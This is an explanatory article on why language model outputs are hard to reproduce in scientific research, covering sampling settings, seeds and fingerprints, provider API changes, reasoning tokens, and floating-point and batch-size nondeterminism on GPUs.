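# Reproducibility of Language Model Outputs in Scientific Research

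## How a language model produces text, and what it means to reproduce it

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Researchers use these models to label documents, score essays, and write and check code. Research is reproducible if someone who repeats it gets the same results as the original researchers. Language models make this harder to achieve than most software does. A model can answer the same question differently twice in a row, and the companies that run the most widely used models change and eventually withdraw them.

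In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had OpenAI's ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles. Some tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation, while others required choosing one of fourteen policy frames. They sent each text in a new session so that no answer could influence the next. They then compared the labels from ChatGPT and from paid crowd-workers with those of students they had trained for the task. ChatGPT matched the students' labels more often than the crowd-workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average.

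Suppose that a colleague downloads the study's files a year later, sends the same prompts and gets different labels for some of the tweets. This may be partly because the model has changed. Gilardi and colleagues give its name as "gpt-3.5-turbo", with no version date, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. But labels also varied within the original study. Gilardi and colleagues ran every task twice at each of two settings, and the two runs agreed on 91% of texts at one setting and 97% at the other. Whether the colleague has found a problem depends on what caused the differences and on what counts as reproducing the study.

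### From scores to words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this to social scientists as a vastly enlarged logistic regression. The model turns the input text into a long list of numbers **h**, which play the part of the predictors. Each possible next token *i* has its own learned list of weights **w**ᵢ, which play the part of the coefficients. The logit zᵢ is the product of the two. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

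P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the user can often set.

A model with a vocabulary of just three tokens, "relevant", "irrelevant" and "unclear", might give them logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 4.48 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 12.87, gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which changes the probabilities to 72%, 27% and 1%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. The last column of the table gives the chance that two independent draws produce the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

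| Temperature | "relevant" | "irrelevant" | "unclear" | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 86% |

At a given temperature T, token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token is exp(gap / T) times as likely as one with a lower logit, so a gap of 0.5 makes "relevant" 1.6 times as likely as "irrelevant" at temperature 1 and 12 times as likely at 0.2.

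Gilardi and colleagues used the highest and lowest of these temperatures, and found 91% agreement between runs at temperature 1 and 97% at 0.2. Agreement in the toy example is only 46% at temperature 1, so most of their texts must have been far less evenly balanced, with one label holding nearly all the probability. The labels that changed came mostly from close calls, which may well be the texts that people find hard too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the humans. This only suggests that the same is true of repeated runs of one model, because the study compared different models.

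After each draw, the software adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes new logits, repeating until it produces a token that marks the end. An early difference between runs therefore changes the input to every later step. This hardly matters for a one-word label, but it matters a great deal for longer answers. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the first run, a 200-token answer would match completely only about 13% of the time.

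Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token. Setting the temperature to 0 is meant to do this. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, but the top token's share approaches 100% as T shrinks, and providers treat 0 as an instruction to take that token. If the logits were identical every time, greedy decoding would always give the same text. On real servers the logits sometimes differ, so answers can diverge even at temperature 0. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates intentional variation, which comes from sampling, from unintentional variation, which comes from logits that shift between identical requests.

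Greedy decoding hides how probable the other tokens were. In the toy example it returns "relevant" every time, so a researcher who sees ten identical answers cannot tell that "irrelevant" had a 35% probability. Logprobs would reveal this, and some services return them for the few most likely tokens. A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1 (−0.55 for "relevant" here).

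### Who runs the model

Most researchers send requests over the internet to a provider that runs the model for them. The requests go through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The provider is often the company that developed the model, as OpenAI was for Gilardi and colleagues.

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. That procedure may include more than one language model, instructions the provider adds to every request, and filters that alter the answer, so what looks like the model's reply is the output of the whole system. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the learned parameters (the weights), the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and enough code and detail for anyone to run the model and see the full set of probabilities it produces for any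 input.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged for as long as they like. Many researchers lack that hardware and pay a host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models on its own machines. Different hosts can run the same weights with different software and chips. Some services pass each request on to a host they select. OpenRouter, a popular one, connects users to more than 60 providers and 500 models, by Chauvin and colleagues' count. The standard advice to social scientists is to use open weights and set the temperature to zero. Higton, Tucker and Barrie tested this advice in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* and found it insufficient when requests go through such a service.

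### Reproducibility and replicability

Different scientific fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computer science. A result is reproducible if a different team can obtain the measurement "with stated precision", using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For computational work, this means getting the same result with the original author's materials. A result is replicable if a different team can get it with a different measuring system, using materials that the team developed completely independently.

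Until 2020 the ACM used these two terms the other way round. It swapped them after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization but left the badges on older papers unchanged, so a "reproduced" badge from 2019 means what a "replicated" badge means now. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the origins of the confusion. From about 1990, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout required his Stanford doctoral students to leave their work so that a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command, and his group called this reproducible research. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. Then a 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two terms with little justification, and others copied it. Many political scientists use "replication" for both.

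The ACM's terms do not fit the case of the relabelled tweets, even when they are used consistently. The colleague has not reproduced the study, because the measuring system is the model, and the model has changed. The work is not a replication either, because it uses the original prompts and texts. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, when they repeated software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They concluded that their work fitted neither definition and used the two terms interchangeably.

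The phrase "stated precision" in the ACM's wording does help. The ACM took its original definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, where nobody expects a second weighing to match the first to the last digit. A laboratory reports how much its readings vary, and a later reading counts as the same if it falls within that variation. Gilardi et al.'s 91% is a stated precision of this kind. If the colleague's labels match the published ones on 90% of texts at temperature 1, that is roughly the agreement Gilardi et al. found when they repeated their own work.

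### Same text, same result, same conclusion

The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) handles the confusion by using the single word "reproducibility" and specifying which kind is meant. For research with language models, it helps to specify which of three things must come out the same: the text, word for word; the measured result, such as a percentage or an average score, within a stated error; or the scientific conclusion. As long as the analysis does not change, identical text guarantees an identical result, and an identical result guarantees the same conclusion. The reverse does not hold, so a failure to reproduce the text does not show that the result or the conclusion would also differ.

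In the tweet study, the model might answer "Relevant" in one run and "This tweet is relevant" in the next, which changes the text but not the label. At temperature 1, the label also changes in about 9% of cases. Random sampling alone could not have reversed the overall finding that ChatGPT beats crowd-workers. The study scored accuracy only on the roughly 79% of texts where two trained students agreed. If all the changed labels were in that group and went from right to wrong, accuracy would drop by about 11 points, but ChatGPT's average lead was 25 points. Sampling might still matter for a single task where the lead was small. A change to the model itself could alter more than 9% of the labels.

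Other uses of the same labels would be much more sensitive to changes between runs. A political scientist might take 1,000 tweets from each of two parties and have a model mark the hostile ones. Suppose the first run marks 300 from one party and 250 from the other, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.01), and a rerun changes 180 of the 2,000 labels. The finding stands if the changes cancel out within each party, even though 9% of the labels are different. But if the totals shift by 10 labels in each party, to 290 and 260, the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.13).

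Real studies can be just as sensitive. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) produced 13 million labels with 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses typical of social science. Judged against the datasets' reference labels, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70% near the significance threshold. The study compared models and prompts rather than repeating old runs, but it is relevant to reproduction because a provider that replaces a model in effect changes the researcher's configuration. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models rated how exposed jobs are to AI, with identical instructions and tasks. They agreed as little as 57% of the time, and a county-level estimate changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending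 on which model did the rating.

A high rate of agreement does not rule this out, because the remaining errors can still lean towards one of the groups being compared. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models rescored the essays from an education experiment, and a model's correlation with the human scores did not reliably predict how much, or in which direction, it would distort the estimated effect of the teaching programme. Perfect repeatability is not a sign of accuracy either. A model that gives the same wrong label every time passes all three tests of reproducibility, but would still be wrong when checked against Baumann and colleagues' reference labels.

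The colleague's labels could differ from the published ones for four reasons. The software may have randomly drawn different tokens. Rounding in the server's arithmetic may have shifted the logits slightly, by an amount that depends on what else the server was processing. The provider may have changed the model, or the hidden components around it, without changing the name. Or the provider may have retired the model, in which case the colleague was using a successor.

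## The settings for repeatable output and their withdrawal

Random sampling is the only cause of differing answers that researchers could once control through the API, using the temperature, top-p, top-k and seed settings. Several leading models no longer accept some or all of these settings.

### What each setting does

Temperature changes the probability of every token, while top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the earlier example, "relevant", "irrelevant" and "unclear" had probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8% at temperature 1. A top-k of 2 or a top-p of 0.9 removes "unclear" and leaves the other two at 62% and 38%. A top-k of 1 or a top-p of 0.5 leaves only "relevant",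 which amounts to greedy decoding.

Setting a seed fixes the random draws without changing the token probabilities. Software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. For example, if each number lies between 0 and 1, a number below 0.574 selects "relevant", one between 0.574 and 0.922 selects "irrelevant", and anything higher selects "unclear". If the seed produces 0.70 in one run, it does so again in the next, and both runs return "irrelevant". A researcher can therefore sample at temperature 1 and still hope to get the same text twice. At temperature 0 there is no draw, so in principle the seed has no effect.

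A fixed seed repeats the output only if the probabilities are the same in both runs. If rounding on the server moves the boundary between "relevant" and "irrelevant" from 0.5741 to 0.5743, a draw of 0.5742 selects a different token. Such a change is unlikely for any single token, but a long answer involves hundreds of draws.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft promised

OpenAI introduced the seed in November 2023, at first for two models. Each response also carried a new field called system_fingerprint, a short code for the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced it. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other request settings and the fingerprint all matched. OpenAI expected its updates to change the fingerprint "a few times a year".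 It did not guarantee identical text, and warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when everything matched.

OpenAI's own demonstration shows how much "mostly" deterministic outputs could vary. The company asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but there were four different texts among them. All five reported the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover, whereas an earlier set of five without a seed included a crewed SpaceX launch. OpenAI credited the seed with the greater consistency, but it had also lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 between the two sets, which would be expected to make the answers more alike with or without a seed.

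Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, ran a cleaner comparison. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* has GPT-4o tell the story of how the universe began at temperature 0.7, three times without a seed and three times with one. The stories without a seed diverge in the first sentence, while two of the stories with a seed are identical and the other diverges in the third sentence. Three runs are too few to estimate how often outputs match, but the seed evidently had some effect. Microsoft was also more pessimistic than OpenAI, saying that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched and that longer responses would generally be less repeatable.

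### Why a fingerprint cannot bring a configuration back

The API returns the fingerprint with the response, so a researcher can record it, and a colleague who later receives a different one knows that the server's configuration has changed. But the colleague cannot request the old configuration, because the API has no setting for choosing a fingerprint. The colleague also cannot tell from the fingerprint what changed. OpenAI has not published its exact meaning, and a new value could reflect new weights, new software or different hardware.

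Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, found that the fingerprint changes far more often than a few times a year, which limits its use as a warning. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, including the names with a version date, which researchers treat as fixed. The most common fingerprint accounted for between 7% and 19% of the responses under each name. Two responses picked at random from the same name would therefore have had matching fingerprints less than 19% of the time, so OpenAI's conditions for "mostly" identical output would rarely have held.

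Ristea and Mavroudis recorded fingerprints but did not compare texts, so they did not establish how often a new fingerprint came with a different answer. Many of the changes may have been harmless, but researchers cannot use a signal that changes all the time to detect when the model has changed. The fingerprints were still somewhat informative in aggregate. Those returned under the general name "gpt-4o" overlapped heavily with those of its August 2024 version and not at all with those of the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to the August version.

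### Where the settings stand now

OpenAI still documents the seed and the fingerprint, but *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older Chat Completions interface, marks both as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this API lacks the fingerprint, and a user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that it had no way to set a seed either. A reply in the same thread called the seed "quite pointless" when token probabilities vary from run to run, and recommended setting top-p to one millionth instead. That setting is in effect greedy decoding, and it can't be used with models that also reject top-p.

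The three largest American developers now restrict temperature and top-p on many of their models, in different ways:

| Model | Custom temperature and top-p | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Cannot be turned off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off | Optional |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Error | Off unless requested |
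| Claude Opus 5 | Error | On by default; can be turned off at effort "high" or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error | Cannot be turned off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Medium level by default |

OpenAI links the restriction to reasoning, the text that many recent models generate before their answer. Its *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so these settings are never available for them.

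Anthropic removed the settings whether or not the model reasons, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026. Anthropic says in its migration guide that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default returns an error on Opus 4.7 and later models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, says that the settings are "silently ignored" and the request succeeds, presumably because OpenRouter removes them before forwarding the request.

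An error stops the script and alerts whoever is running it. If the service ignores the setting, a script that specifies temperature 0 runs normally, and its user may report a temperature that was never applied. Google's API also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, though Google says that future generations will return an error. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* had already strongly recommended leaving these settings unchanged.

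In their migration advice, the providers say more about what to use instead of these settings than about why they withdrew them. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt, and adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". Google suggests putting explicit rules in the system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation, "to improve determinism".

Clearer instructions may well make outputs more repeatable. A definition of "relevant" that settles borderline tweets would widen the gap between the logits, so repeated draws would agree more often. With only two possible labels and a gap of 3, two runs would agree 91% of the time at temperature 1. But the software would still draw at random, and rewriting an old study's prompt to make it more repeatable changes the question the model is asked.

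### Reasoning that cannot be turned off or read

Reasoning makes output harder to repeat because, unlike temperature, it increases the number of tokens a model generates. A model that labels a tweet directly may need only one token, while a model that reasons first may generate hundreds or thousands. At the 99% match rate per token assumed earlier, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would match completely about once in 23,000 attempts. Different reasoning can still lead to the same label, but the label depends on a long, randomly drawn text that the researcher did not ask for and often cannot read.

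Anthropic's recent models show how quickly reasoning became standard. Opus 4.7 reasons only if the request asks for it, while Opus 5 reasons unless the request turns it off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* announced that users of that model cannot turn it off. By default, the API also returns the reasoning without its text. Users can change a display setting to receive a summary, but Anthropic warns that the model might decline requests to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. If two runs give different labels, a researcher using the default settings has no record of where the reasoning diverged.

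Researchers cannot fix the length of the reasoning either. Older Claude models accepted a maximum number of reasoning tokens, called a budget. From Opus 4.7 onward the API rejects the budget, and the length varies with the task and with a setting called effort, which runs from "low" to "max". Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and says that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. Two studies that report "high" effort on different models may therefore have given them quite different amounts of reasoning.

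A researcher might save a conversation with Opus 5.5 and rerun its last step on another model to find out whether the answer depends on the model. In most cases the other model cannot read the reasoning that Opus 5.5 produced earlier in the conversation. The API drops that reasoning and the request still succeeds, so the new model has less information than Opus 5.5 had. Anthropic provides a report of what the API dropped only if the researcher requests it.

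### How much researchers lost

There is a good case that researchers lost little when these settings were withdrawn. Temperature 0 did not give identical text even in OpenAI's demonstration, and a researcher who trusted it could mistake an answer only slightly more probable than the alternatives for a firm one.

Close calls are common when a question has several acceptable answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) examined 6,572 combinations of a model and a one-word task, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. In the median combination, the most common answer made up 71% of the responses, so greedy decoding would have hidden the other 29%. Tweet labelling is presumably more one-sided. The study also found that the spread of answers is repeatable. When it split one model's responses into two halves, the halves differed by a median of 0.075 on a scale where 0 means identical. Halves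 from different models differed by 0.489. If a researcher asks many times and reports the proportions, a colleague can therefore check them, even though the individual answers vary.

But asking many times costs money, and providers removed the cheaper alternative, logprobs, at the same time. Estimating the 35% probability of "irrelevant" from ten repeated answers leaves a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a hundred answers leave 5. A study of 6,183 texts would need more than 600,000 requests to reach that precision for every text. (On a model that reasons first, logprobs would be less informative, because they would describe the label only after one particular piece of reasoning.)

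Low temperature was useful even when it did not produce identical text. For example, it made Gilardi and colleagues' labels more consistent between runs. Researchers using Opus 5.5 cannot choose a low temperature. Nor can anyone repeat a temperature-0 study under its original settings on a model that lacks this control, so a difference in the results could come from the settings as well as from the model. This mainly affects users of closed models, since researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still set all of these controls.

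### What a researcher can still set and record

The effort level is now the main control, and researchers should set it explicitly because the default changes between models. The default is "high" on Opus 5 and "medium" on Opus 5.5. Google's default changed in the opposite direction. It is "medium" on Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, and "high" on its successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026). A script that omits the setting would therefore run at a different effort level after a switch from the older model to the newer one in either pair.

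Researchers can also restrict the form of the answer by giving OpenAI's models a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, so that a labelling task can return only the allowed labels. This removes variation in wording, though the choice of label can still vary. Repeating each request and taking the most common label gives some of the stability of greedy decoding. In the toy example, the most common of 100 answers would be "relevant" about 99% of the time.

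Each response also includes details worth saving. OpenAI returns the model name, the time, the number of reasoning tokens and the service tier used, which can differ from the one requested. When the reasoning text is hidden, a large shift in the number of reasoning tokens between two runs at the same effort level suggests that something has changed. For Claude models, researchers should save the reason each response ended and check whether they have switched on automatic fallback. With this option, if Opus 5 refuses a request, Anthropic reruns it on another model, such as Opus 4.8, so a dataset labelled with one model's name could contain answers from two.

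## Why identical requests diverge even without random sampling

Identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature 0 because their logits vary. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates the resulting rounding with a format that keeps three digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250.

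Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 from left to right. The first sum is 1253.4, which it stores as 1250, and the second is 1273.4, which it stores as 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, then 1276.8, which it stores as 1280. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

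Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only 128 different numbers from 1 up to 2. FP32, the 32-bit format, can represent about 8.4 million. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 first and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

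GPUs, the chips that run most language models, reduce this problem by keeping running totals in FP32 and converting them to BF16 only when they store the result. A different order of addition then usually changes only the last digits of the total, so the stored number stays the same unless the total was close to a rounding boundary. But computing the logits for a single token takes billions of additions even in a fairly small model, so some totals will fall near a boundary.

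### Why the order changes between requests

A GPU performs thousands of calculations at once. A common explanation for the divergence is that these parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding differs from run to run. Yuan and colleagues, for example, describe the order of addition as "determined by thread scheduling".

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argues that GPUs adding numbers in a varying order is not the main reason identical requests diverge. He multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in BF16 and got exactly the same result every time. A GPU adds numbers in order of arrival only when its program uses an operation called an atomic add, and the programs that compute a model's logits hardly ever do. Either one core computes the whole sum, or several cores compute partial sums that the program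 combines in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore compute the same logits.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used open-source programs for running models. Results repeated to the last bit as long as the GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Separate GPUs of the same type, rented from two different companies, also gave identical results. The exception was a group of models whose weights had been compressed to integers, for which vLLM sometimes used a program containing atomic adds, and repeated runs diverged. Atomic adds, the common explanation for divergence, therefore account for it in only a few setups.

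The difference between runs is usually the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Servers batch requests because a single request would leave most of a GPU's cores idle. Requests join and leave the batch while others are still being processed, so its size can change from one token to the next, and the software divides the work differently for different sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it between the cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds the numbers one after another. In the three-digit format, the numbers 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4 add up to 1300 when split and 1290 when added sequentially.

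The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the user does not control it and normally cannot see it. The variation therefore looks random to the user, even though the GPU does nothing random. The content of the other requests in the batch does not seem to matter. In Cankaya's tests, changing their words never affected the result, while changing the number of requests often did. Some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results because the software divided the work the same way for both.

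A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result regardless of batch size. This is a stronger property than giving the same result when the identical computation is rerun, and standard GPU software does not have it.

### Making the three main operations batch-invariant

Many steps in a model work on each number separately, so batch size does not affect them. He identified three operations that involve long sums and rewrote the GPU program, or kernel, for each.

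Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token to keep them within a workable range. To do this, the kernel has to add up the squares of all the numbers in the list. In a large batch, each core adds up complete lists from start to finish. In a small batch there are fewer lists than cores, so a standard kernel splits each list between several cores. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a list, which leaves cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch takes little time anyway.

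**Matrix multiplication** accounts for most of the arithmetic. Each number in the output is a sum of products. A standard kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each core one tile. If a small batch yields too few tiles to occupy the GPU, the kernel also splits individual sums between cores. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds the products in a different order. He's kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

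He measured a speed loss of about 20% compared with Nvidia's own software. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a 63% loss when they tested the same kernel on matrices of the size that Llama-3.1-8B uses. The kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for Nvidia's software.

In attention, each token draws information from the tokens before it, so the sums run across the text as well as along each token's list of numbers. The order of these sums can therefore depend on how the server divides the text. Servers may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces, and they cache the results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

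Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32, and there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it processes all 128 together, it needs only four blocks and adds the values in a different order. Horace He solved this by putting the new tokens into the cache before attention begins, so that the kernel always processes one continuous sequence.

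The kernel must also split long sequences between cores. A standard kernel cuts each sequence into enough equal pieces to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and five pieces of 200 under another, which moves every boundary. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. It splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768 whatever the load.

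### One thousand answers to the same request

To measure how much identical requests diverge, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the answers gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 later diverged from one another. When He repeated the test with the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Only the kernels changed, so the experiment is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences.

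Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true, and a researcher checking Feynman's birthplace would have recorded the same result each time. The test did not measure whether any of the 80 texts reached a different conclusion.

### How a rounding error changes a word

Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. This requires two tokens to be almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show such a case, in which two runs of the same request diverged:

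| Token | Probability in run 1 | Probability in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities gives the gap between their logits. In the first run, the logit of "know" was 0.125 higher than that of "have", and in the second the two were practically equal. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would explain the whole difference.

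In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary. They ran models from four companies on four types of GPU, 50 times per setup. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only for tokens between roughly 20% and 80%. This follows from the softmax. If two tokens compete and one has probability p, a small shift δ in the gap between their logits changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, and a probability of 99% by about 0.1 points.

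For most tokens, the top candidate is much more probable than the next, for instance when the token completes a word the model has already begun. Fu and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use the token probabilities from a single run to find where an answer might easily change, instead of repeating the request many times. This requires logprobs, which OpenAI no longer provides when its newest models use reasoning.

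The risk of divergence grows with the length of the answer, as it does with random sampling. If each token has a 0.1% chance of diverging from an earlier run, the chance that all the tokens in a 1,000-token answer match is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. The chance is 90% for a 100-token answer and 99.9% for a one-token label.

The Feynman test suggests that the risk of divergence per token can be higher than 0.1%. No text appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. That match rate implies an average risk of at least 0.25% per token. The risk is concentrated at a few near-ties, such as the one at token 103, and is close to zero elsewhere.

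Once two answers to the same request differ, they rarely match again for long. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches, and compared the 512-token answers. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. After the first difference, however, the next matching stretch was usually close to zero tokens long.

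### The effect on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences change measured results. They gave four small models a set of mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding throughout. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They then calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. (FP16 is another 16-bit format, with eight times the resolution of BF16.)

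| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, is high partly because AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation is about 2.7 questions. This is still enough to matter in a comparison, since two laboratories that correctly ran the same model on different machines would typically differ by about four questions, or 13 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation is about five questions, or one point.

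The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, and their AIME'24 scores varied more than those of the other two. Longer answers have more near-ties between possible next tokens where the text can change, and a changed word early in the reasoning can lead to a different solution. For the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, the length of the answer to the same AIME'24 question varied across the configurations with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

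Different text often led to the same score. In BF16 precision, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave differing answers to 90% of the MATH500 questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.83 points, or about four questions.

These results do not isolate the effect of batch size, because the configurations also differed in the type and number of GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels would therefore not have removed all of the variation. Yuan and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those most researchers use through an API. The study later appeared at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

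Using FP32 for all calculations greatly reduced the variation. The order of additions still affects rounding, but FP32's rounding steps are 65,536 times finer than BF16's, so the differences seldom change which of two tokens ranks higher. For the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, the share of MATH500 questions on which the text differed between configurations fell from 99.6% to 5.8%. On the hardest programming benchmark, it was still 24%.

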